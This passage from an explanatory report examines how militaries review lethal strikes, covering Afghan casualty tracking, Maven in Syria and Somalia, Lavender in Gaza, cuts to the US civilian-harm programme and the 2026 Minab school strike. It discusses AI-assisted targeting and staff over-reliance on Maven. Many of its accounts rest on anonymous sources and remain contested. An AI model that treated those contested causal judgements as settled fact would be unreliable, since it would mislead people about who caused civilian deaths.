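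A hurried review could also have wrongly blamed the Tornado's crew. In July 2003 Government Executive was still reporting that the jet had apparently missed the zone cleared for friendly aircraft. The British board later found that the crew had followed the published speed and height procedures. The board thought the jet might have taken a different route if those procedures had accounted for where the Patriot batteries were.

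The military already knew about the identification problem, so slow investigation was not the main obstacle. Philip Coyle, a former Pentagon testing director, said that tests as far back as the early 1990s had revealed communication problems in telling friend from foe. Mode 4 performed poorly in later exercises. The Defense Science Board was "puzzled" that the problem had never attracted enough support for a robust fix.

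The panel recorded no further Patriot shootings of friendly aircraft in the rest of the 30-day campaign. This is weak evidence that the corrections worked, partly because Iraqi forces were collapsing by then. Also, even if the earlier rate of two shootings in about 14 days had continued, there would have been roughly a one in ten chance of no more in the remaining days.

### Incident data in Afghanistan

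A long war gives reviewers more cases and more time. In 2008 ISAF, the NATO-led force in Afghanistan, set up a civilian casualty tracking cell at its headquarters. The cell collected units' reports of suspected civilian casualties so that staff could look for recurring causes. Recurring causes included air strikes on houses during firefights and shootings of drivers who came too close to checkpoints or convoys.

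Commanders issued new orders in response to such incidents. In July 2009, about two months after a US air strike killed dozens of civilians in the village of Granai, General Stanley McChrystal told his subordinates to limit air support against residential compounds. The cell's data could show that Granai was part of a pattern, but McChrystal might have issued the order without the data, since the Afghan government was also demanding changes.

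Sarah Sewall, then at Harvard, and Larry Lewis, an analyst at CNA, led a study of civilian casualties in Afghanistan for the US military in 2010. They argued that forces could reduce civilian harm without making missions less effective. Lewis later studied classified data on air strikes from mid-2010 to mid-2011 and found that drone strikes were about ten times as likely to cause civilian casualties as strikes by crewed aircraft. A commander who looked at one strike at a time could easily have missed this difference. The two kinds of aircraft may have flown different missions, so the difference does not show that drones caused the extra harm.

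The United Nations counted 828 civilians killed by pro-government forces in 2008, 596 in 2009 and 440 in 2010. Civilian deaths from air attacks fell faster, from 552 to 359 to 171, a drop of 69%. ISAF more than doubled in size over roughly the same period, so a smaller force does not explain the decline.

Other changes might explain the fall in deaths. With more soldiers on the ground, units may have relied less on aircraft. Insurgents were also using more roadside bombs, which give foreign troops fewer occasions to call in a strike. No province kept the old rules for comparison. Still, deaths fell most from the kind of attack that the 2009 directive restricted, which makes Afghanistan the strongest evidence for delayed review among these cases. The corrections were rules for people, so commanders could issue them without retraining a model.

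### The vehicle at Barisha

A strike in Syria shows how little the public may learn when AI is involved. In October 2019 US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the village of Barisha. Three men were driving home from work at an olive press, about 300 metres away. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that Maven detected a vehicle human observers had missed, and that the ground commander then called in an attack. Helicopters hit the men's vehicle, killing two. The third, Barakat, lost his right arm.

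Barakat told the US broadcaster NPR that he and his friends were civilians. The US military rejected his claim of harm. After an NPR investigation, the Pentagon opened a second review but never released the results. The public learned of Maven's part in the raid only in 2026, from the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*.

If Barakat's account is true, the AI output may still have been correct, because Maven reportedly detected a vehicle and there was one. The error would then be the judgement that the people inside were a threat, which a detector trained to find vehicles cannot make. Engineers who scored Maven on this case could have recorded a success. A useful correction would have been a rule about what else a commander must know before attacking a newly detected vehicle near a raid. Because the Pentagon did not publish the second review, outsiders cannot tell whether anyone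 made such a rule or whether the reviewers considered Maven's part.

### Civilian deaths in Somalia after Maven arrived

Maven's object detection reached Somalia in December 2017, according to Manson. Airwars, a British group that records civilian harm, already had years of data on alleged US strikes there. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, November 2026), a joint investigation by The Intercept and Airwars, used these data to compare the two years before Maven with the two years after. The counts below come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), and the deaths per 100 strikes are calculated from them.

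| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per 100 strikes | 39 | 52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the increase in strikes accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 reflect a higher death rate per strike. One of Maven's purposes was to find more targets, so it could have contributed to the increase in strikes. Even a tool that made each strike somewhat safer could still increase total deaths if it led to more strikes.

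The comparison cannot show that Maven caused either increase. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Strikes there had previously required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed, but his administration loosened those rules and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. These changes could have raised the death rate without any AI.

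The share of harmful strikes rose from one in seven of 64 strikes (about nine) to one in five of 153 (about 31). With numbers this small, chance could easily produce the difference.

Shabibi concludes only that no evidence shows Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The Somali figures are consistent with this, but the looser rules could have hidden a benefit. A Palantir spokesperson responded that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. Manson reports that the first Maven models correctly detected less than 30% of objects in unfamiliar terrain, and at times less than 10%. These figures may not apply to Somalia, because developers had trained the early models on thousands of hours of drone footage from there.

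A better test would compare strikes on targets that Maven had flagged with other strikes in the same months and under the same rules. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and it may not always know. In February 2024, one of 85 US strikes on a single night killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, in al-Qaim, Iraq. Press.lv's *Проект Maven* reports that an official had said the military used Maven's algorithms to help select targets for the operation. The military later said it could not determine whether it had used AI for the strike that killed al-Rawi.

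In 2025, US Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of possible civilian harm for its strikes in Somalia, according to DeCamp (2026), in *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia*. By early December 2026, it had acknowledged 106 strikes there that year.

### Post-strike checks in Gaza

A military can also choose not to check the results of its strikes. In 2024, +972 reported that, to save time, the military had stopped checking strikes on low-ranking men marked by Lavender, the AI tool whose recommendations analysts reportedly approved in about 20 seconds. In earlier operations, its sources said, intelligence staff checked whether a strike had killed the intended person and how many civilians had died, partly by listening to relatives' phone calls. After the change, the sources said, they often did not know whether the target himself was dead.

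The Israeli military rejected the magazine's wider account. It said its procedures require staff to assess the expected military advantage and civilian harm for each target individually. This assessment takes place before a strike, so the military's answer does not show whether anyone checked the result afterwards.

If the sources are right, the military gave up its most direct way of finding out whether the tool's error rate was 10%. It would also have missed any pattern in the errors, such as the tool repeatedly confusing men with similar names. The need to save time could justify checking fewer strikes, but it doesn't justify skipping the checks entirely. Checking 400 randomly chosen strikes would be enough to estimate a 10% error rate to within about three percentage points, and ten people could do it in a week if each check took an hour.

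### The US programme for reducing civilian harm

After the Kabul strike and press investigations of other strikes, the US Defense Department tried to make this kind of learning a regular practice. The defense secretary ordered a plan in January 2022, and the department published the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan that August. The plan listed 133 actions under 11 objectives, to be completed by the end of September 2025.

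The Department of Defense Inspector General (2026) traces the plan largely to nine studies published between 2013 and 2022. The Government Accountability Office found that the plan covered 61 of the studies' 68 recommendations. Some of those recommendations were therefore about nine years old before a department-wide plan addressed them.

Under the plan, commands would receive staff to map where civilians live, challenge target identifications and assess reports of harm. The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence would advise them and share lessons. A common database would store every incident in the same format. If two commands each struck a misidentified aid vehicle, reviewers could see from the database that both had the same problem.

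By the end of 2024 the department had hired more than 160 people for this work, according to Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector's Report*. Its author works for the Center for Civilians in Conflict, which supports the programme. In February 2025 the inspector general judged six or seven (the main text and an appendix give different counts) of the 11 objectives mostly complete. The Army had finished three of five test releases of the database and expected to start using it that October.

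In February 2025 the acting policy chief and the Army secretary proposed eliminating or greatly reducing the centre. By April 2026 Hegseth had announced no decision, but much of the work had stopped. The Army ended funding for the database, and many staff left or moved to other jobs, including at Central Command. The steering committee had not met since December 2024. The inspector general reported in May 2026 that the department had not fully completed any objective by the deadline. According to Just Security, about 10% of the original staff remain, and the centre has seven staff.

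Corrections can be short-lived, as red-team training shows. The Air Force inspector general recommended a red team after the Kabul strike of August 2021. The Army held its first course at a reopened red-team school two years after the strike, then stopped funding the instructors in 2025.

The programme had problems before the cuts. Fourteen parts of the department struggled to hire qualified people, and the steering committee did not name the offices responsible for each action until December 2024. The department also had not decided how to tell whether the plan was working. In 2024 the Government Accountability Office found that some officials did not know what would count as an improvement. It recommended performance goals and measures, but the department did not agree. So nobody can say with confidence whether the programme reduced harm while it was growing.

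The department denies breaking the law. Its under secretary for policy told the Department of Defense Inspector General that it had appointed the senior official the statute requires and that the centre still had full-time staff. The inspector general replied that the law also requires the official and the centre to carry out specific tasks, and left both of the report's recommendations open. Sean Parnell, the chief Pentagon spokesman, told Stars and Stripes that final decisions were pending and that the department remained committed to minimising civilian harm.

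Wes Bryant, who led harm assessments at the centre until he was forced out in 2025, calls the inspector general's report a "whitewash" in The Intercept's *Internal Pentagon Report Reveals Hegseth Is Willfully Putting Civilians in Danger*. He says the centre has no budget and no access to investigations. This goes further than the inspector general's description, though both agree that the centre has lost much of its capacity.

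The department still reviews some strikes. In August 2026, its annual report on civilian casualties accepted that a 2025 US attack on a port in Yemen had killed 80 civilians and another that year on a detention centre there had killed 68. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) reports that the department also accepted five deaths in a third incident in Yemen, and that Airwars had brought all three incidents to its attention. Airwars recorded at least 224 civilian deaths in at least 30 incidents during the seven-week campaign.

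The findings appeared about 16 months after the strikes, too late to affect that campaign. They also concern harm that better identification may not prevent, since the port was the intended target and most of the people killed worked there. To prevent a similar strike, reviewers would need to examine how planners estimated the number of workers present and why they considered the attack acceptable.

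## The Minab school strike of February 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, two US Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school and its grounds in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The planners apparently believed the school was a naval facility. The building had stood there for years, so they did not have to skip a second check to hit it in time. The US campaign continued for weeks, so even a delayed review could have protected other people.

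### Confirmed facts and anonymous accounts

The US government has confirmed very little. On 19 May Admiral Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that preliminary findings had "correlated" the strike with US forces, according to Zee News. Weapons analysts had already identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, a missile Iran does not have. President Trump had at first blamed Iran without offering evidence, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026). In June he said "nobody" had purposefully attacked the school.

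Satellite images and the school's website also show that the building was a school. But nearly everything known about decisions inside Central Command, which carried out the strike, comes from unnamed officials. The fullest account is a Bloomberg investigation, which the Los Angeles Times published in September as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*. Its main sources took part in the Pentagon's internal investigation, so they were well placed to know what went wrong, but outsiders can't check their account against the documents.

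Counts of the dead differ. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that Minab's prosecutor put the total at 156, including 120 schoolchildren and 26 teachers, while independent investigators counted 157, including 123 children. In March, Military Times reported at least 168 deaths, citing UN and Iranian officials.

### How the school stayed on the target list

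The school stands on land that was once part of a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Military Times reports that Amnesty International used satellite images to determine that the wall separating the school from the compound was built between 2013 and 2016. Bloomberg's analysis found that the walls and separate entrances were complete by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground.

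In 2019 a US intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool was not connected to MIDB, the main military intelligence database, which staff use to develop targets. MIDB continued to list the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the entry. The database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entry. The Decoder reports that MIDB's automated replacement is years behind schedule.

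According to The Decoder, the New York Times reported that the imagery used for the target was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, when the wall and the play markings were already there. The label may therefore have misled reviewers more than the age of the imagery did. Someone who believes the whole site is a naval base may mistake a new wall for a change inside the base.

In late February 2026 the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming air assault, and Central Command looked for strikes that would paralyse Iran's military before it could respond. The Revolutionary Guard's navy was a high-priority target. Staff entered the Minab site into Maven under its old classification, and it became a recommended target for the first day. Preparing target lists took hours in past conflicts, but staff using Maven did much of that work in several minutes, according to the Los Angeles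 Times. US forces then struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

### What each check could have caught

The table lists the checks that existed or that staff thought existed. The times are estimates based on the earlier assumption that a person needs about ten minutes to check one target.

| Check | What reportedly happened | Would it have caught the error? | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database maintenance | An analyst's 2019 note never reached the target database | Yes | Minutes, at any time in almost seven years |
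| Target vetting (optional) | Unclear whether it took place | Yes, with a current outside source | About 10 minutes |
| Review 24 to 48 hours before the strike | Unclear whether anyone requested a comparison of images | Yes, with such a comparison | About 10 minutes |
| Civilian-harm team | Nobody on the team reviewed the site | Probably | 10 minutes or more |
| Stale-data warning from Maven | Staff expected one, but none is known to have appeared | Only with newer data to compare | Seconds |

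Database maintenance required the least work of these checks, because an analyst had already noticed the change, which was the difficult part. Someone only had to copy the note into the target database or connect the two systems. Either step would also have protected the school in any later war plan. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, has said that targeting withered as a career while the military concentrated on counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it. That shortage could explain why the entry went uncorrected for so long, but it does not excuse using the entry without checking it again.

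Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but The Decoder reports that it remains unclear whether this included formal vetting. That makes it hard to say what failed. A former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting before the first day of a campaign. If the targets were vetted, the vetters missed a school with its own website and social media accounts. A vetter who consulted only the target database would have found support for the old label, and so would a lawyer or commander who read a file based on that entry. Their shared reliance on the entry would have made this a common-cause error. A web search would have provided separate evidence. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) notes that Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings.

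Albergotti also describes the review that normally happens 24 to 48 hours before a strike. People check each target and, if they see an anomaly, ask for computer vision software to compare old and new satellite images pixel by pixel. In the Minab case, a reviewer with outdated information would have had little reason to ask for the comparison, although only the comparison was likely to reveal that the site had changed. The military could avoid this problem by running the software on every fixed target first and having people examine the differences. Examining them would take staff time, because the software would also flag harmless changes such as new roofs.

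Central Command's civilian-harm team had shrunk from ten people to one. Press accounts differ on the timing. Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, says the administration ended the wider programme in 2025, while Military Times reported in March 2026 that this team had been cut the month before. At ten minutes a target, one person would have needed about 21 eight-hour days to check 1,000 targets, and ten people would have needed just over two.

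The officials who spoke to Bloomberg blamed both the cuts and a decision not to involve the team in planning. Review by the team had become routine but was not mandatory, so even a full team might not have seen the file. According to the Los Angeles Times, it is unclear whether a review would have raised questions about the site. It probably would have if the team had mapped civilian sites from current sources, because such a map should show a school that had been open for about ten years.

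Some staff at Central Command expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, and the investigators could not explain why. These staff were relying on a check that the software apparently did not perform, which is different from accepting a wrong answer from it, and they may have looked less carefully as a result. A written list of what Maven does and does not check would have taken a few minutes to read. A reliance drill that planted an outdated entry in a target file could have shown whether anyone had understood the list.

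According to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, CNN's sources say that senior commanders ignored warnings about out-of-date intelligence on potential targets in Iran for the sake of "expediency", and that this led directly to the strike. Reports do not make clear whether any warning named the Minab site. Even with only a general warning, staff could have prioritized their checks by starting with the entries that had gone longest without an update.

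None of these checks needed to delay the war by much. At ten minutes a target, 11 people could have checked 1,000 fixed targets in two eight-hour days. Planners who wanted surprise could have removed one building from the list and struck everything else on time. Current Tomahawks can also be redirected to a new target in flight, though this would have helped only if somebody had discovered the school after launch.

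### The UN mission's finding on verification

The UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran published its findings on 17 September. According to the Los Angeles Times, it found that the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" that the building was a military target. This is the test in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I. The mission considered the failure to update the databases and confirm the target more than negligence. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack.

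Strong public evidence supports the finding on verification. The Times of Israel's *UN mission* lists the features that the mission thought made the school easy to recognise, including murals, signs and playgrounds, all publicly visible before the strike. It adds that, according to public reporting, satellite images appear to show children in the courtyard. The strike was planned, and its target was a fixed building. The US government chose the pace of the assault, which weakens any argument it might make that checking over 1,000 targets in a few days was impractical.

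The mission's finding of recklessness is harder to establish because it requires evidence of what people knew. The mission concluded that US forces directed the strikes at the school while "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". It relied partly on statements in which Trump and Defense Secretary Hegseth dismissed practices for avoiding civilian harm, according to Truthout's *UN Inquiry Finds US Strike on Minab, Iran, That Killed 123 Children*. Those statements show the two leaders' attitude, but not what the officers who approved this target knew about it. CNN's account of ignored warnings would be more direct evidence if documents confirmed it. If nobody at Central Command had a particular reason to doubt the entry, the case would look more like negligence.

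The mission concluded that the school was the intended point of impact, partly because more than one strike hit it. This rules out a stray missile but not an outdated database entry, since a force that mistook the school for a naval building would also aim at it deliberately and might hit it more than once. Press coverage has sometimes made the finding sound stronger than it is. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, writes that the mission found that the United States intentionally targeted a school building and rejected the possibility of an accidental hit.

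The mission is not a court and used the standard "reasonable grounds to believe", which is lower than the standard for a criminal conviction. It had no evidence from the US government, which did not answer its requests. The Pentagon declined to comment on the report. A White House spokeswoman replied that the UN Human Rights Council, which receives the mission's reports, had "accomplished nothing for human rights".

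### The dispute over AI's part

People initially suspected AI, partly because of reports that Maven used Anthropic's Claude. On 12 March more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether AI had identified the school as a target and whether a person had verified it. Six days later, former military officials and people familiar with the campaign told Albergotti that people were to blame. They said analysts had built the target list over decades and had failed to recognise changes in satellite images or to add public information about the school. They also said the military uses AI mainly to find unknown or moving targets, whereas this site was already on file. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error because it can take in far more information than the human-led system.

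That argument is about what an AI system could do if it had current images or access to the web. Maven had an old classification, and nobody has shown that anyone used it to check for more information.

The officials involved in the Pentagon investigation put more weight on AI, saying that some personnel had relied too much on Maven. They described this as one of several failures, along with old intelligence, haste and the staffing cuts. Palantir responded that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts told Bloomberg that the government has primary responsibility for the data, and that users often come to understand such tools differently from what the contract says.

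These positions are largely compatible. The error began in a database that people maintained, and reliance on Maven may have made them less likely to notice it. Palantir's statement concerns contractual responsibility and software faults, so it could be true even if staff relied on Maven too much.

It is much less clear whether the strike would have happened without Maven. The slower process gave staff hours when someone might have looked at the site again, but earlier reviews over several years had not led anyone to correct the entry. Without the software, though, US forces might not have reached so many targets on the first day. Staff could have used the time it saved to check targets, but the order for a rapid assault shortened the time for finalising them.

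Accounts of Claude's role also conflict. The Decoder reports that the model suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, while Albergotti describes it as scanning and summarising documents. Nobody has published the logs that would show what Claude or the rest of Maven produced for the Minab site, who opened the file, and what they read before approving it. Without those logs, outsiders cannot tell whether the software raised the site's priority or passed on a choice planners had already made.

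### An investigation without a published report

The Pentagon learned the basic facts quickly but has not published an explanation.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 28 February | Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the US was responsible | Anonymous officials |
| By 5 March | An initial inquiry found US forces likely responsible | Reuters report |
| March | The full investigation began | Anonymous officials; the Pentagon confirms an investigation |
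| April | The investigators sent findings to Central Command | Anonymous official |
| 19 May | Cooper linked the strike to US forces | Public statement |
| September | The report was nearly complete but unpublished | Anonymous officials; the Pentagon called the investigation ongoing |
| October | Hegseth's advisers planned to hold the report until after the November elections | Anonymous sources |

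The Reuters date comes from Stewart and Ali (2026), *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* describes the plan to wait for the elections, but adds that officials had not made a final decision on timing. On 22 November, 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), drawing on The Atlantic, still described the causes of the strike as undisclosed. No news outlet appears to have reported the release of the Pentagon's report by early December.

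The military could have corrected its procedures in private even if its public report was slow, but CNN's sources suggest that this was difficult. They say Central Command "locked down" the interviews with people involved in the strike and gave only a few officers access, although the interviews could have helped commanders who were still launching strikes.

As of early July, nobody had ordered a standard intelligence review either, which CNN's sources called unprecedented for such a noteworthy strike. The review is the third stage of battle damage assessment in such cases, when analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), examine all the available evidence. The first two stages, completed within a week, covered basic questions such as whether the missiles had hit the intended target.

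The sources gave CNN two explanations. One source said that the DIA review could not run alongside the independent investigation led by a general from outside Central Command. Another said that the Pentagon wanted to avoid a repeat of 2025, when a DIA assessment contradicted Trump's claim that US strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme. The Jerusalem Post reported that the head of the DIA lost his job after that assessment. The first explanation is plausible for a delay. If the second is right, other analysts have less reason to report errors.

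The investigators had reason to take their time. An official told CNN that they had to trace layers of mistakes going back years, and if they had rushed, they might have blamed only the last officer to approve the target. But Central Command did not need the full history to protect other sites. By March, people briefed on the preliminary findings were already pointing to outdated DIA intelligence. Commanders could have ordered staff to compare every remaining fixed target with a recent image and a public map.

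US forces struck about 12,000 more targets by 9 April. Even if all of them had been fixed sites, a ten-minute check of each would have taken 2,000 person-hours, or five eight-hour days for 50 people. Nobody has said publicly whether Central Command ordered such a check. The check would still have been useful after April, because US forces began another series of attacks in July and Trump was considering more in November, according to 72news.ru.

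Congress has tried to force the report's release. In June senators sought to block Hegseth's travel funds until the Pentagon submitted the investigation (ABC News, *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report*, 2026). The House committee's defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the committee the final report within 30 days of its completion, but this would have no effect while the Pentagon calls the investigation ongoing. The Senate's draft also includes a provision meant to compel the report's release.

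Cooper told Congress that Central Command was focusing on civilian protection, and in October its headquarters held a symposium on the subject with technical experts and some allies. Neither his statement nor the symposium shows whether staff now check targets differently.

### The function added to Maven

Palantir made the most specific reported change. After the strike, it added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind each target, look for reasons to rule the target out, and flag errors that people may have missed. This account comes from one unnamed person familiar with the matter, who told Bloomberg that the functions had already caught some anomalies.

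In effect, Palantir added the kind of check that some staff had thought Maven already performed. The person did not explain which sources the new functions read. If they read only the main target database, they could pass the Minab entry again, because the entry may have been internally consistent. To catch the error, they would need to check the entry against the analyst's 2019 note, a recent satellite image or a public source that listed the school.

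The phrase "some anomalies" is little evidence of how well the functions work. Five anomalies might be all the errors on a list or five out of 100, and an anomaly might be a misspelt place name. The person did not say how many targets were examined, what share of known errors the functions caught or how often they raised false alarms. Too many false alarms could lead staff to dismiss the warnings without reading them.

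The Pentagon could learn more by giving the functions the Minab file as it stood on 27 February 2026, along with the sources they can normally search, and seeing whether they stop it. But that would be only one case, and Palantir's engineers probably had it in mind when they built the functions. A fairer test would mix old entries that analysts have since confirmed were wrong with a larger number of correct ones. Until someone runs such a test, staff who expect Maven to catch stale intelligence won't know how well it does so.
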